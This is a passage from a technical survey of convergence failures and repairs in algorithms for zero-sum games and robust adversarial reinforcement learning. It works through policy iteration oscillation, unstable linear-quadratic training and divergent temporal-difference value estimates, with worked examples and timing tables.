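The results were reversed in the 3×3 game, where alternating best response cycled and naive policy iteration found the equilibrium at once. The two schemes thus fail for different reasons. Alternating best response computes long-run values correctly but optimises against a single opponent. Naive policy iteration lets both players react within the one-step game but uses outdated values for everything after it.

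### Newton's method with steps that are too long

With only one unknown, the whole Bellman operator fits in three lines. Solving the one-step game for every V gives

```
V below 6         TV = 3 + 0.75 V     solution (a1, u1)     next value 12
V from 6 to 10    TV = 6 + 0.25 V     solution (a1, u2)     next value  8
V above 10        TV = 1 + 0.75 V     solution (a2, u2)     next value  4
```

The last column is the joint value of the solution, which naive policy iteration uses as its next V. This value is also where the line on that row meets TV = V, so each round is one step of Newton's method. The slope of T increases at V = 10, as it does for a maximum, and decreases at V = 6, as it does for a minimum. With a single agent, the slope of the operator can change in only one of these directions.

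The Bellman residual, TV − V, measures how far V is from solving the equation. It is −2 at V = 12 and +2 at V = 4. Around V = 12 the residual changes by 0.25 per unit of V, so Newton's method takes a step of 8 to remove a residual of 2. But below V = 10 the residual changes by 0.75 per unit, and the solution is only 4 away, at V = 8. The step is twice as long as needed and lands at V = 4, where the same error sends the next step back to V = 12.

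Whether policy iteration oscillates in this game depends on the starting point. Any V strictly between 6 and 10 leads to the equilibrium in one round. Of the four deterministic pairs, (a1, u2) and (a2, u1) start from V = 8 and converge, while the other two oscillate. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's convergence conditions exclude such games, and later researchers changed the algorithm to try to do without them.

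### Evaluating the worst case approximately

The oldest fix is to use Hoffman and Karp's worst-case evaluation. In van der Wal's game this means comparing two numbers, but with many states the evaluation can take long enough to cancel the benefit of needing few rounds. Badger and colleagues tested small versions of a gambling problem, on which Hoffman and Karp's scheme took a median of 14.4 seconds and plain value iteration took 8.7.

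The adversary's problem doesn't need an exact solution in every round. Kaufman and Schaefer (2013) solve it to a fixed precision, and Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2021) tighten the precision as the rounds proceed. Badger and colleagues timed the second method at 10.6 seconds on the gambling problem. On small random games it took 0.6 seconds, slightly slower than the exact version's 0.5.

Ren and colleagues replace the adversary's exact choice with a smooth formula in their smoothing policy iteration. If x(b) is the value of adversary action b and σ(b) is its current probability, the minimum over b becomes

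```
−(1/ρ) · log  Σ σ(b) · exp(−ρ · x(b))
```

As ρ grows, this number approaches the lowest x(b) among the actions with positive probability. In van der Wal's game, when the protagonist mixes a1 and a2 equally and the adversary mixes u1 and u2 almost equally, the error falls from 8.9 per cent at ρ = 1 to 0.86 per cent at ρ = 20. The paper presents a convergence proof and reports that its method solves the game while naive policy iteration fails.

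Van der Wal's game shows a gap in the proof. If the adversary plays u1 with certainty, the formula gives u2 no weight for any ρ. Evaluating (a1, u1) then returns the joint value 12 instead of the worst-case value 8, and the next update leads to (a2, u2), as in naive policy iteration. Smoothing policy iteration therefore oscillates from this start too. The error bound behind the proof uses the adversary's largest action probability, but it should use the probability of the most damaging action. For (a1, u1), the bound is zero, but the actual error is 4.

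This does not show up in the published comparison because Ren and colleagues start naive policy iteration from (a1, u1) but smoothing policy iteration from the nearly even mixtures. Those mixtures have a joint value of about 7.9, between 6 and 10, so naive policy iteration would also have converged from there. Giving every adversary action a fixed positive weight avoids the problem. Ren and colleagues test such a version, with equal weights, and reject it as less accurate. At ρ = 10, it estimates the value of a1 as 8.09 instead of 8.

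### Shortening the step

Filar and Tolwinski (1991) kept the fast joint evaluation but changed the length of the step. Their algorithm computes the Newton step from V to the joint value of the new pair. It tries the full step first, then progressively shorter fractions of it, and accepts the first that reduces the sum of squared Bellman residuals by at least a set fraction of the reduction predicted from the slope at V. This criterion is known as Armijo's rule.

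In van der Wal's game, the full step from V = 12 to V = 4 leaves the squared residual unchanged at 4, so the search rejects it. If the search halves the step each time, the next candidate is V = 8, which is the solution.

The published proof was meant to show that the algorithm converges in general. If every step lowers the squared residuals, no table can recur, so the algorithm cannot cycle. But the proof also requires an acceptable fraction to exist in every round. Pérolat and colleagues suspected a gap there in 2016, and Badger and colleagues confirmed it with a game in which no fraction is acceptable.

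Their game has three states, a discount factor of 0.6 and a protagonist with only one action. State 2 gives a reward of −1/2 on every move forever, and state 3 gives +1/2 forever. In state 1, which gives about −0.71, the adversary chooses whether to go to state 2 or state 3. State 2 is clearly better for the adversary. But if the algorithm starts with V = 0 in every state, the two choices look equally good, and it may pick state 3.

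The Newton step then raises the value of state 3 and lowers the value of state 2. After any movement in that direction, however small, the adversary strictly prefers state 2, and the residual in state 1 grows. If the algorithm takes a fraction α of the step, the sum of squared residuals changes by about

```
0.12 α  +  1.13 α²
```

which is positive for every α above 0. The search tries ever smaller fractions, rejects all of them, and never finishes. The slope predicted a reduction because it assumed that the adversary would keep choosing state 3. The starting point V = 0 sits exactly on a bend of the squared residual, where one slope cannot describe both sides.

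Filar and Tolwinski's theorem assumed a different start, in which every entry of V equals the largest reward. Badger and colleagues obtained the same failure from that start by slightly changing the rewards and the discount factor. They argue that even if an algorithm rarely lands exactly on a bend, the line search might also approach one in ever smaller steps without passing it, but they do not construct a game in which this happens.

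Since the protagonist has no choices, this game is a single-agent problem for the adversary, and naive policy iteration solves it. The full step gives state 2 a value of −1.25 and state 3 a value of 1.25, the adversary then picks state 2, and the next evaluation is exact. The line search rejects this full step because it raises the residual, but even with one agent, the residual can rise temporarily on the way to the solution.

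### Alternating choices and lookahead

Bertsekas relies on the contraction property instead of searching for a better step length. His algorithms let the players choose in turn rather than jointly, and they evaluate policies with an operator that shrinks errors by the same factor whatever the current policies are. The convergence proof therefore doesn't need monotone improvement. Winnicki and Srikant note the drawback that the algorithm must store considerably larger tables, and they know of no version that replaces those tables with a function approximator.

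Winnicki and Srikant's own repair adds lookahead to naive policy iteration. Before choosing new policies, the algorithm applies the Bellman operator T to V several times, which moves V closer to the equilibrium value:

```
repeat
    apply T to V, H − 1 times
    (π, σ) ← solution of the one-step games built on V
    evaluate (π, σ) for m steps, starting from V
```

With H = 1 and an unlimited m, this is naive policy iteration. In van der Wal's game, H = 3 is enough to stop the oscillation. Two applications of T take 12 to 10 and then to 8.5, or 4 to 6 and then to 7.5, and from either 8.5 or 7.5 the next policy pair is the equilibrium. H = 2 may not stop it, because one application of T takes 12 to exactly 10 and 4 to exactly 6. Two solutions tie at each of these values, and the oscillation continues if the solver picks the wrong one each time.

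For games in general, Winnicki and Srikant prove convergence when

```
γ^(H−1) · [ 1 + 2(1 + γ^m) / (1 − γ) ]  <  1
```

The condition restricts only the algorithm's settings, so a large enough H satisfies it for any discounted game. With exact evaluation of each pair, it requires H = 9 at γ = 0.75, H = 30 at γ = 0.9 and H = 529 at γ = 0.99. Each application of T requires solving a one-step game in every state, so meeting the condition at high discount factors takes a lot of computation.

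The guaranteed speed is also low. At γ = 0.75 and H = 9, the theorem guarantees that each round reduces the error to at most 80 per cent of its previous size. Nine steps of plain value iteration, which solve the same number of one-step games, reduce it to at most 7.5 per cent. The theorem therefore shows that the lookahead outweighs any harm from the joint evaluation, but not that the joint evaluation helps. Winnicki and Srikant point out that programs such as AlphaZero already use lookahead, so practical systems may satisfy part of the condition. They also extend the analysis to linear approximations of the values.

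### Residual-conditioned policy iteration

Badger and colleagues keep naive policy iteration as it is and add a test that decides whether to use its result. Their algorithm, residual-conditioned policy iteration, takes the residual of a table to be the largest absolute entry of TV − V over all states. Leaving out the allowance for rounding errors in the one-step games, it works as follows:

```
repeat
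    (π, σ) ← solution of the one-step games built on V
    U ← J(π, σ)                                 # as in naive policy iteration
    if γ^m · residual(U)  >  γ · residual(V):
        V ← TV                                  # discard U
    else:
        apply T to U until residual(U) ≤ γ · residual(V)
        V ← U
```

Each application of T multiplies the residual by at most γ, so the test checks whether m applications are guaranteed to bring the residual of U down to the target. If they are, the algorithm corrects U and keeps it. Otherwise, it takes an ordinary value iteration step, which reaches the target by itself. Either way, every round multiplies the residual by at most γ, so the algorithm cannot return to an earlier table.

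In van der Wal's game with m = 0, the first round starts from V = 12 and computes U = 4. The residual is 2 at both values, which is above the target of 1.5, so the algorithm discards U and moves to TV = 10. The residual there is 1.5, and two solutions tie. If the solver picks (a1, u2), the joint value is 8 and the game is solved. If it picks (a2, u2), the joint value is 4 again, so the algorithm discards it, moves to 8.5, and reaches 8 in the next round.

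Unlike Filar and Tolwinski's search, the fallback is always available. It doesn't use slopes, so it works even where the residual has kinks. For a chosen tolerance ε, the algorithm stops when the residual is at most (1 − γ)ε/(2γ), which is ε/198 at γ = 0.99. Neither player can then gain more than ε by deviating. The algorithm never needs more rounds than the bound for value iteration. In the worst case, it discards every joint evaluation and does the same computation as value iteration, plus the work of solving the linear equations for the discarded evaluations.

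How to choose m is still an open question. A small m discards more evaluations, while a large m may use many applications of T to correct a bad evaluation. Badger and colleagues suspect that no single value is best.

The test requires the exact residual in every state, and computing it requires a complete table of rewards and transition probabilities. A robot simulator supplies only sampled transitions, and no algorithm can check every state when the states are continuous. Badger and colleagues restrict their claims to known models and leave for later work the connection with learning from experience.

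### Running times

Badger and colleagues timed the algorithms on randomly generated problems, including games and inventory problems. In the games, each player has between one and ten actions per state. In the inventory problems, a shop decides how much stock to order while an adversary shifts the transition probabilities within a limit. The large games have 200 to 1,000 states, and the large inventory problems have 40 to 200. The entries are median times in seconds, and a dash marks methods that were too slow for the large problems.

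| Algorithm | Small games | Large games | Small inventory | Large inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 3.4 | 253.0 | 2.4 | 23,629.6 |
| Worst-case policy iteration | 0.5 | – | 0.4 | – |
| Naive policy iteration | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 87.2 |
| Filar and Tolwinski | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 86.9 |
| Winnicki and Srikant | 1.0 | – | 0.8 | – |
| Residual-conditioned, m = 0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 87.8 |
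| Residual-conditioned, m unlimited | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 84.8 |

On the large inventory problems, the median running time is more than six and a half hours for value iteration and under a minute and a half for naive policy iteration. This difference explains why researchers kept trying to repair naive policy iteration for decades after van der Wal's example.

Naive policy iteration still failed on some problems, which the medians do not show. Its residual fell rapidly to zero on the large random games, but on the large inventory problems Badger and colleagues saw the residual stop falling and the algorithm get stuck in a cycle between poor value estimates, as in van der Wal's game. So the failure also occurs in generated problems that nobody designed to produce it. Filar and Tolwinski's algorithm did not get stuck in these tests. Its largest residual sometimes rose, because its line search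 controls the sum of squared residuals, not the largest one.

Residual-conditioned policy iteration was as fast as naive policy iteration and did not get stuck, so the safeguard added almost no running time on these problems. In the table from Badger and colleagues, it was about two orders of magnitude faster than value iteration on the large games and inventory problems, but its advantage was much smaller elsewhere. They describe its advantage over other convergent algorithms as "several orders of magnitude". On large gambling problems, in which a player with limited money bets repeatedly until reaching a target or going broke, the new algorithm took 54 seconds and value iteration took 107. The only reward in that problem comes at the target, and each application of T carries information about it back by one bet. Evaluating the current policies exactly helps little until that information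 arrives.

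## A linear control system that alternating training destabilises

Van der Wal's game has bounded rewards, so its values can only oscillate. In many control problems, the state can grow without limit, and the cost with it. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied RARL's alternating schedule to such a problem. They used linear dynamics, linear policies and exact gradients, so neither neural networks nor sampling noise can explain the failures they found.

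### The system

The state x changes at each step according to the protagonist's control u and the adversary's disturbance w:

```
next state      =  A x + B u + C w
cost of a step  =  Q x² + Ru u² − Rw w²
```

The protagonist minimises the total cost and the adversary maximises it. The term −Rw w² penalises the adversary for larger disturbances, in place of a hard limit on their size. Because the game is zero-sum, this penalty benefits the protagonist by the same amount.

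Both policies are proportional to the state, with u = −Kx and w = −Lx. In general K and L are matrices, but in the example that Zhang and colleagues use, each player learns a single number:

```
A = 2.7    B = −0.45    C = −0.15    Q = 1    Ru = 1    Rw = 2.0736
equilibrium:  K = −5.4957,  L = 0.8834
```

Without any control, the state would grow 2.7-fold at every step. With both players active, each step multiplies the state by m = A − BK − CL. If |m| < 1, the costs form a geometric series, and from a starting state of 1 they add up to

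```
total cost  =  (Q + Ru K² − Rw L²) / (1 − m²)
```

A policy K is *stabilising* if the state shrinks to zero when the adversary does nothing, which requires |A − BK| < 1. In the example, this holds for K between −8.22 and −3.78.

A policy is *robustly stabilising* if it is stabilising and the adversary's best response to it also has a finite payoff and leaves the system stable. For a system with one state variable, the condition is

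```
|C| / √Rw  ·  √(Q + Ru K²) / (1 − |A − BK|)   <   1
```

The left side measures how strongly the system amplifies a disturbance. For systems with several state variables, the corresponding measure is the H∞ norm, which is standard in robust control and gives the largest amplification over all frequencies. In the example, only values of K between about −6.66 and −4.95 satisfy the condition.

| K | \|A − BK\| | Robustness test | Worst-case cost |
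|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 1.33 | infinite |
| −5.4957 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 34.0 |
| −6.6 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 54.1 |

### When the adversary has no best response

Suppose training starts at K = −4.6 and L = 0. This pair is stable, and the adversary moves first. As L rises, the adversary pays more for its effort, but the state also decays more slowly:

| L | m | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 36.7 |
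| 1 | 0.78 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 102.6 |
| 2.4 | 0.99 | 513 |

The cost goes to infinity as L approaches 2.47, where m reaches 1. The adversary therefore has no best response, and following its gradient destabilises the system. Zhang and colleagues observed this instability even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, so large steps did not cause it.

A constant disturbance shows why the test predicts this. At K = −4.6, a disturbance of 1 at every step moves the state to 0.15/0.37 ≈ 0.41 from zero. The protagonist's penalty is then about 3.64 per step and the adversary's about 2.07, so the adversary gains by continuing forever. The square root of 3.64/2.07 is 1.33, the value of the test. At K = −6.6, the most damaging disturbance alternates in sign, and the protagonist's penalty is only 1.88 per step, less than the adversary's.

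The penalty on the adversary's effort, Rw, determines whether any robust policy exists. The test value is lowest at K = −6, and if Rw were below about 0.83, no linear policy would pass the test. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in systems that are hard to stabilise. A powerful adversary is easier to learn in these systems than a stable policy, and it can then destabilise the system, bias the training data and make the protagonist less robust.

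### When the protagonist profits from instability

Alternating best response can fail even from a robustly stabilising start. From K = −6.6, the adversary's training converges to L = −2.5606, with a total cost of 54.1. The protagonist then trains against this fixed adversary.

With L frozen, the adversary's effort is proportional to the state, so its charge Rw w² becomes 13.6x². The protagonist receives this amount as a credit at every step, while the state itself costs it only 1x². The net weight on x² is therefore 1 − 13.6 = −12.6, and apart from the cost of its own control, the protagonist gains when the state is large. Moving K towards zero saves control effort and also keeps the state large for longer:

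| K | m | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | −0.65 | 54.1 |
| −5 | 0.07 | 12.5 |
| −4 | 0.52 | 4.6 |
| −3.5 | 0.74 | −0.8 |
| −3 | 0.97 | −53.7 |
| −2.93 | 0.997 | −775 |

The total cost falls without limit as K approaches −2.92, where m reaches 1, so the protagonist has no best response either. Zhang and colleagues again found that training eventually enters the unstable region even with steps of 10⁻¹⁰.

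The failure occurs because the negative weight on x² outweighs the protagonist's control effort near the edge of stability. At the equilibrium the net weight on x² is also negative, at −0.62, but the control effort outweighs it at every K near the edge. Against L = −2.5606, the control effort at the edge is only 8.6x², which leaves a net gain of about 4.0x² per step. The state decays more slowly as K approaches the edge, so the total gain grows without bound.

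The joint cost improves throughout the protagonist's turn, but the worst-case cost becomes infinite once K rises above −4.95. Above −3.78, the protagonist cannot stabilise the system by itself. At K = −3, the state would grow by 35 per cent per step without the adversary. Only the frozen adversary's disturbance, which now counteracts that growth, keeps m below 1.

This is divergence in the strict sense, although K stays bounded. Once the system is unstable, the total cost is no longer finite and training cannot continue. On a physical machine, an unstable controller could also cause damage.

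Whether alternating best response fails depends on the starting value of K. From K = −5, exact best responses move the protagonist to −5.79, then −5.34, then −5.58, and each round cuts the distance to the equilibrium by 40 to 50 per cent. From K = −6.4, the protagonist's first best response is K = −4.68, which fails the robustness test, so the adversary's next problem has no solution.

Both failures depend on an adversary that can push harder as the state grows and is penalised for its effort. If the disturbance were capped and unpenalised, a stabilising protagonist would keep the state bounded and would not be rewarded for the adversary's effort. The example therefore does not prove that RARL destabilises robots whose adversaries have capped forces. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, one reviewer noted that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice, and another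 regretted that the analysis covers only controllers that observe the whole state.

### One protagonist step per solved adversary problem

Zhang and colleagues repair the schedule with a double loop, a form of the cautious gradient variant that fully retrains the adversary before each protagonist step. The inner loop starts from a stable pair such as L = 0 and finds the best response L(K):

```
repeat
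    L ← best response to K
    K ← K − η · (gradient of the cost in K, with L frozen) · Σ⁻¹
```

The matrix Σ adds up the products of the state variables along a run, and multiplying by its inverse gives the *natural* policy gradient. For the example, let p be the worst-case cost of K from a starting state of 1. The step size must satisfy

```
η  ≤  1 / (2 (Ru + B² p̃))        with   p̃ = p Rw / (Rw − C² p)
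```

If K is robustly stabilising, Zhang and colleagues prove that the next K is too. The argument resembles the monotonicity proof for worst-case policy iteration. Consider the cost of using a new policy K′ for one step against the worst disturbance, with worst-case cost p for the old policy afterwards:

```
Q + Ru K′² + p̃ (A − BK′)²
```

This expression equals p at K′ = K. The natural gradient step is an ordinary gradient step on it, and the limit on η prevents the step from overshooting the minimum. The expression therefore never rises above p, so further steps of K′ keep the worst-case cost at or below p. A large step against a frozen L does not guarantee this, because the adversary's reply can change too much.

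At K = −6.6, p is 54.1 and the largest permitted η is about 0.018. If we recompute this limit every round and take the largest permitted step, K moves from −6.6 to −5.78, then −5.52, then −5.50. The worst-case cost falls from 54.1 to 35.0 after one step and to 34.0 after two. With one control variable, the largest permitted step goes exactly to the minimum of the expression above, so the double loop becomes Hoffman and Karp's scheme.

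For the general case, Zhang and colleagues prove convergence to the equilibrium K at a rate of O(1/N), where N is the number of protagonist updates, if η satisfies the limit computed at the starting policy. This rate is slow, since cutting the error bound tenfold takes ten times as many updates. Each update also requires a complete inner loop, but that loop converges much faster because its error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The outer loop also speeds up close to the equilibrium.

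### Finding a robust start

The theorem requires a robustly stabilising K at the start, but a designer may have only a stabilising one. For this case, Zhang and colleagues propose lowering the H∞ norm before adversarial training begins. They raise and lower each entry of K slightly, measure the norm each time to estimate its slope, and adjust K to reduce the norm until it is below 1.

The example starts from the failed policy K = −4.6 with a step size of 0.007. By the test's formula, about 55 steps bring K into the robust range. Adversarial training from there converged to the equilibrium, even with single alternating steps instead of the double loop.

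The method needs a way to compute the norm, from a known model or an estimate based on data. The norm can have kinks where its slope is undefined, and Zhang and colleagues leave a convergence guarantee for this stage to future work. A reviewer also asked whether classical robust control could find the policies when the system matrices are known, which would make adversarial training unnecessary in that case.

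### Single steps, and games that are not zero-sum

The double loop is not always necessary. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, taking one adversary step per protagonist step worked well from robustly stabilising starting points, and updating both players simultaneously with the same step size often worked too. From other starting points, these methods sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Taking several adversary steps per protagonist step sometimes failed even from a robustly stabilising starting point, and no one has yet proved which starting points are safe.

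Simultaneous steps succeed in the linear-quadratic game but spiral away from the equilibrium on f(x, y) = xy, because xy has no curvature in either player's own direction to damp the rotation. In the linear-quadratic game, the cost near the equilibrium curves upwards in K and downwards in L, which pulls both players back if the steps are small enough. This argument applies only close to the equilibrium.

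The pull towards equilibrium can disappear when the players' costs are not exact opposites. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which each player minimises its own cost. Both players want to keep the state small but weight its components differently, so neither is an adversary. The researchers sampled 1,000 systems at each of many parameter settings. Depending on the setting, simultaneous gradient steps would almost surely avoid the equilibrium in 0 to 25 per cent of the systems. In two such games, players that started close to the equilibrium moved away and settled into a cycle, and their average policies did not approach the equilibrium either.

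Despite the paper's broad title, this negative result does not cover zero-sum linear-quadratic games, where Mazumdar and colleagues state that small gradient steps always converge locally. Removing the adversary's effort from the protagonist's cost would eliminate the perverse credit, and the protagonist would again benefit from keeping the state small against a frozen adversary. But the two costs would no longer be opposites, so the zero-sum guarantees would no longer apply.

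### Different learning speeds in finite games

Timescale separation approximates the double loop with less computation. Both players take gradient steps, but the adversary uses a much larger learning rate, so it stays close to its best response while the protagonist changes slowly.

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this works in finite zero-sum Markov games that stop with positive probability at every step. Winnicki and Srikant cite this result, which was first presented in 2020. For an error of ε, the slow player's learning rate scales as ε^10.5 and the fast player's as ε^6. Ignoring constants, the fast player's rate at ε = 0.1 is about 30,000 times the slow player's.

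The proof relies on gradient dominance, which means that when one player's policy is fixed, every local optimum of the other's problem is also a global one, even though the problem may have a complicated shape. The slow player can therefore follow the gradient of its worst-case value without getting stuck at a poor policy. The number of episodes this takes depends on how hard it is to reach the important states from the starting distribution.

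The guarantee is weaker than convergence to an equilibrium pair. It covers only the slow player's average worst-case value over all its policies during training, so the last policy has no guarantee. The players must also agree in advance which one learns slowly. These limits are acceptable for robustness training, since one program controls both learners and only the protagonist's policy matters afterwards.

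Daskalakis and colleagues also recall a 1990 result by Anne Condon for games in which only one player acts in each state. Training can cycle if both players run policy iteration independently or both compute best responses, but it converges if one runs policy iteration and the other always computes a best response. As in the double loop, the asymmetry helps because the slower player always reacts to its current worst case.

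*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) uses both versions to defend the protagonist against an attacker that controls another agent in the same environment. The attacker may have only partial control, in which case the other agent follows the attacker's policy with a fixed probability at each step and its normal policy otherwise. With tabular policies and a fully solved attacker, reaching an average error of δ takes a number of protagonist steps proportional to 1/δ². With two learning rates, the protagonist's rate scales as δ⁸ and the attacker's as δ⁴, and the bound on the number of steps is looser.

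In Kuhn poker, a very small card game, Liu and colleagues could solve the attacker's problem by searching the game tree. Training with this search converged fastest and varied least, and training with two sufficiently different learning rates came close. In RoboSumo, where two simulated robots wrestle, equal rates produced larger oscillations than different rates in the one run whose scores they plotted. Newly trained attackers also won less often against the protagonist trained with different rates than against protagonists trained with equal rates, self-play or fictitious play. The theorem does not cover these RoboSumo results because the policies are neural networks.

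Symmetric updates can also come with a guarantee in a known finite game. Li keeps naive policy iteration's joint evaluation and symmetric updates, but adds a penalty to the one-step game that discourages extreme action probabilities. The penalty smooths the kinks in the Bellman operator T, which makes Newton's method reliable near the solution. The algorithm then weakens the penalty by a constant factor each round, slowly enough for the policies to follow the solution as it moves to the equilibrium of the original game.

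With an entropy penalty, the guaranteed convergence is slow. For a game with two actions per player and a discount factor of 3/4, as in van der Wal's example, the error bound shrinks by only about 0.5 per cent per round, compared with 25 per cent for value iteration. The proof also assumes exact evaluations and finitely many states, so it does not apply to the linear system.

### Unknown or noisy dynamics

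The double loop was one of several early fixes for linear-quadratic games. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash* (2019) had already separated the two players' updates into nested loops, but its algorithm projected each new policy back into a set known to be stable. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) removed the projection. In its method, one player leads and the other follows, and the leader converges quadratically if it uses a quasi-Newton step, which accounts for curvature.

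Learning from measured data adds errors to every update. Pang and Jiang show in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* that policy iteration for single-agent linear-quadratic control tolerates small errors. Errors could matter more in the game, because a noisy step near the edge of the robust range can leave the adversary with no best response.

*Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite Horizons* (2026) addresses unknown dynamics in systems with random noise and keeps the nested structure. Its algorithm runs the system with exploratory inputs, uses the recorded data to improve one player's policy until the value estimate settles, and only then updates the outer loop.

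*An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) instead estimates the dynamics while the system runs. It selects a model that is compatible with the data and for which the equilibrium equations have a solution, then uses that model to compute stabilising policies for both players. Its convergence result assumes persistent excitation, meaning the inputs vary enough to reveal all the dynamics. The paper leaves relaxing or justifying this assumption to later work.

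Wu, Zhu and Su (2026) return to simultaneous updates in *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games*. Their method starts from a stabilising policy and works directly with K and L, without storing a value function, but produces the same sequence of policies as simultaneous policy iteration. It converged in a simulation of power-grid frequency control and reduced computation and memory in larger tests.

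## Value estimates that grow without bound under function approximation

In the linear control system, the cost grew because the state could grow. Learned value estimates can grow without limit even in a finite game with bounded rewards, where the exact values stay bounded. This can happen while the protagonist's and adversary's policies are both fixed, so it does not require them to cycle.

### Temporal-difference learning

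Exact evaluation solves one equation per state, which requires a model of the game and a table. A critic learns from sampled steps instead. Suppose the current pair of policies moves from state s to state s′ and the protagonist receives reward r. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses r + γV(s′) as a target for V(s) and adjusts the critic's parameter w to bring V(s) closer to it:

```
error  =  r + γ V(s′) − V(s)
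w      ←  w + α · error · (slope of V(s) in w)
```

Here α is the learning rate. The target contains the critic's own estimate V(s′), which is called bootstrapping. This lets the critic learn from single steps without waiting for an episode to end, but each update can also change later targets. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies bootstrapping as the root of divergence because bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise any fixed objective, so their updates can keep raising the estimates.

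When values are stored in a table, updating V(s) doesn't change any other entry. The contraction property of the Bellman operator then ensures convergence if training keeps visiting every state and the learning rate decreases at a suitable rate. With a function approximator, one parameter affects the values of many states, so raising V(s) may also raise V(s′) and therefore the next target for V(s).

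### A two-state example with a replay buffer

A small constructed example shows how value estimates can grow without bound. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to the end of the episode, and every reward is 0, so both states have a true value of 0. The critic has one parameter, w, and estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w. It can therefore represent the true values exactly, with w = 0.

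The states for the updates come from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that many algorithms reuse to save simulation. Suppose the buffer dates from an earlier adversary that ended nine out of ten episodes in state 1, for instance by knocking Hopper over. The current adversary always lets the robot reach state 2. The algorithm draws a stored state and simulates one step from it with the current pair:

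```
state 1:   error = 2γw − w     slope 1     change in w =  α (2γ − 1) w
state 2:   error = 0 − 2w      slope 2     change in w = −4α w
```

If a share p of the samples is state 2, one expected step multiplies w by

```
1 + α [ (1 − p)(2γ − 1) − 4p ]
```

At γ = 0.99, the estimate grows whenever p is below about 0.20. Fresh episodes of the current pair visit both states equally often, so p = 0.5 and w shrinks. The old buffer holds ten visits to state 1 for each visit to state 2, which makes p about 0.09. With α = 0.1 and a start at w = 1, the expected results are:

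| Source of the states | p | Factor per step | w after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh episodes | 0.50 | 0.849 | below 0.0000001 |
| Old buffer | 0.09 | 1.053 | about 170 |

After 1,000 steps on the old buffer, w is about 2 × 10²². A smaller learning rate α only slows the growth, because α does not affect the sign of the bracket. Tabular estimates would converge on the same data, because the estimate for state 2 would fall to 0 and the estimate for state 1 would then fall to 0 too.

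In the example, the Bellman operator still contracts the estimates, but fitting the critic undoes the contraction. Applying the operator to the estimates (w, 2w) gives (1.98w, 0), so the largest entry falls from 2w to 1.98w. The critic can only represent multiples of (1, 2). With the old buffer, the multiple with the smallest squared error, weighted by how often each state occurs, is about (1.41w, 2.83w). This fitting step, called a projection, therefore raises the largest entry above its original value of 2w. A projection never increases the weighted average of the squared entries, and the Bellman operator contracts the largest entry, but neither guarantee covers the two steps together.

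Many critics in deep reinforcement learning estimate the value of an action in a state, and these can have the same mismatch without any new simulation. Training updates their estimates for actions stored in the replay buffer, but the targets use the actions that the current policies would take next. If the new adversary's actions are rare in the buffer, training seldom corrects the estimates that the targets depend on.

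van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, analyse an older version of the example, in which state 2 can lead back to itself. The policy then visits state 2 several times for each visit to state 1, so w can grow even if training samples both states equally. The title refers to Sutton and Barto's name for the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from another policy's data. In single-agent training, the data go out of date only when the agent changes. In adversarial training, they also go out of date when the adversary changes, even if the protagonist is frozen.

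### Divergence with one fixed policy and fresh data

Discarding old data is enough to keep value estimates bounded if the critic is linear, meaning that its estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. *A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Orabona, 2025) proves that the simplest form of TD learning then converges at a rate of about 1/√T after T steps, without artificial limits on the weights.

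Nonlinear critics have no such general guarantee, as John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 1997. Their example has three states in a ring. At each step, the process stays where it is or moves to the next state, each with probability 1/2. All rewards are 0, so the true values are 0 as well. The critic has one parameter θ, and with simplified constants its estimate for state i (0, 1 or 2) is

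```
V(i)  =  exp(εθ) · cos(θ + 2πi/3)
```

As θ rises, the three estimates trace a spiral that grows slowly if ε is a small positive number. The average estimate at the next state has the same form, but it is half as large and a sixth of a turn further along. To shrink the estimates, the critic would have to lower θ, which would turn them away from this target. TD learning therefore raises θ. Averaged over the three states, which the process visits equally often, the expected step is

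```
θ  ←  θ + (α/2) · exp(2εθ) · [ 0.433γ − ε(1 − γ/4) ]
```

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bracket is about 0.35 for every θ, so θ increases forever. Each full turn multiplies the size of the estimates by about 1.87.

*Learning to Play* (2026) describes the 1997 result as a failure of off-policy learning with nonlinear approximators, but its data come from the policy being evaluated. The spiral is contrived, and nothing suggests that ordinary neural networks have this shape. Still, the example shows that some nonlinear critics can fail to converge even with fresh data and a frozen adversary.

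### Worst-case values under projection

Worst-case evaluation stopped the oscillation in van der Wal's game, but it does not prevent this kind of divergence. Tamar, Mannor and Xu (2014), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation*, study a problem in which nature picks the transition probabilities in each state from a permitted set. For a fixed policy, their operator adds the immediate reward to γ times the lowest expected next-state value that nature can produce. Like the ordinary operator, it contracts the largest error. But with a linear critic, a projection follows each application of the operator, so convergence is again not guaranteed.

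Tamar and colleagues prove convergence if some β below 1 satisfies

```
γ · P(s′ | s)  ≤  β · P̂(s′ | s)      for every permitted P and all s, s′
```

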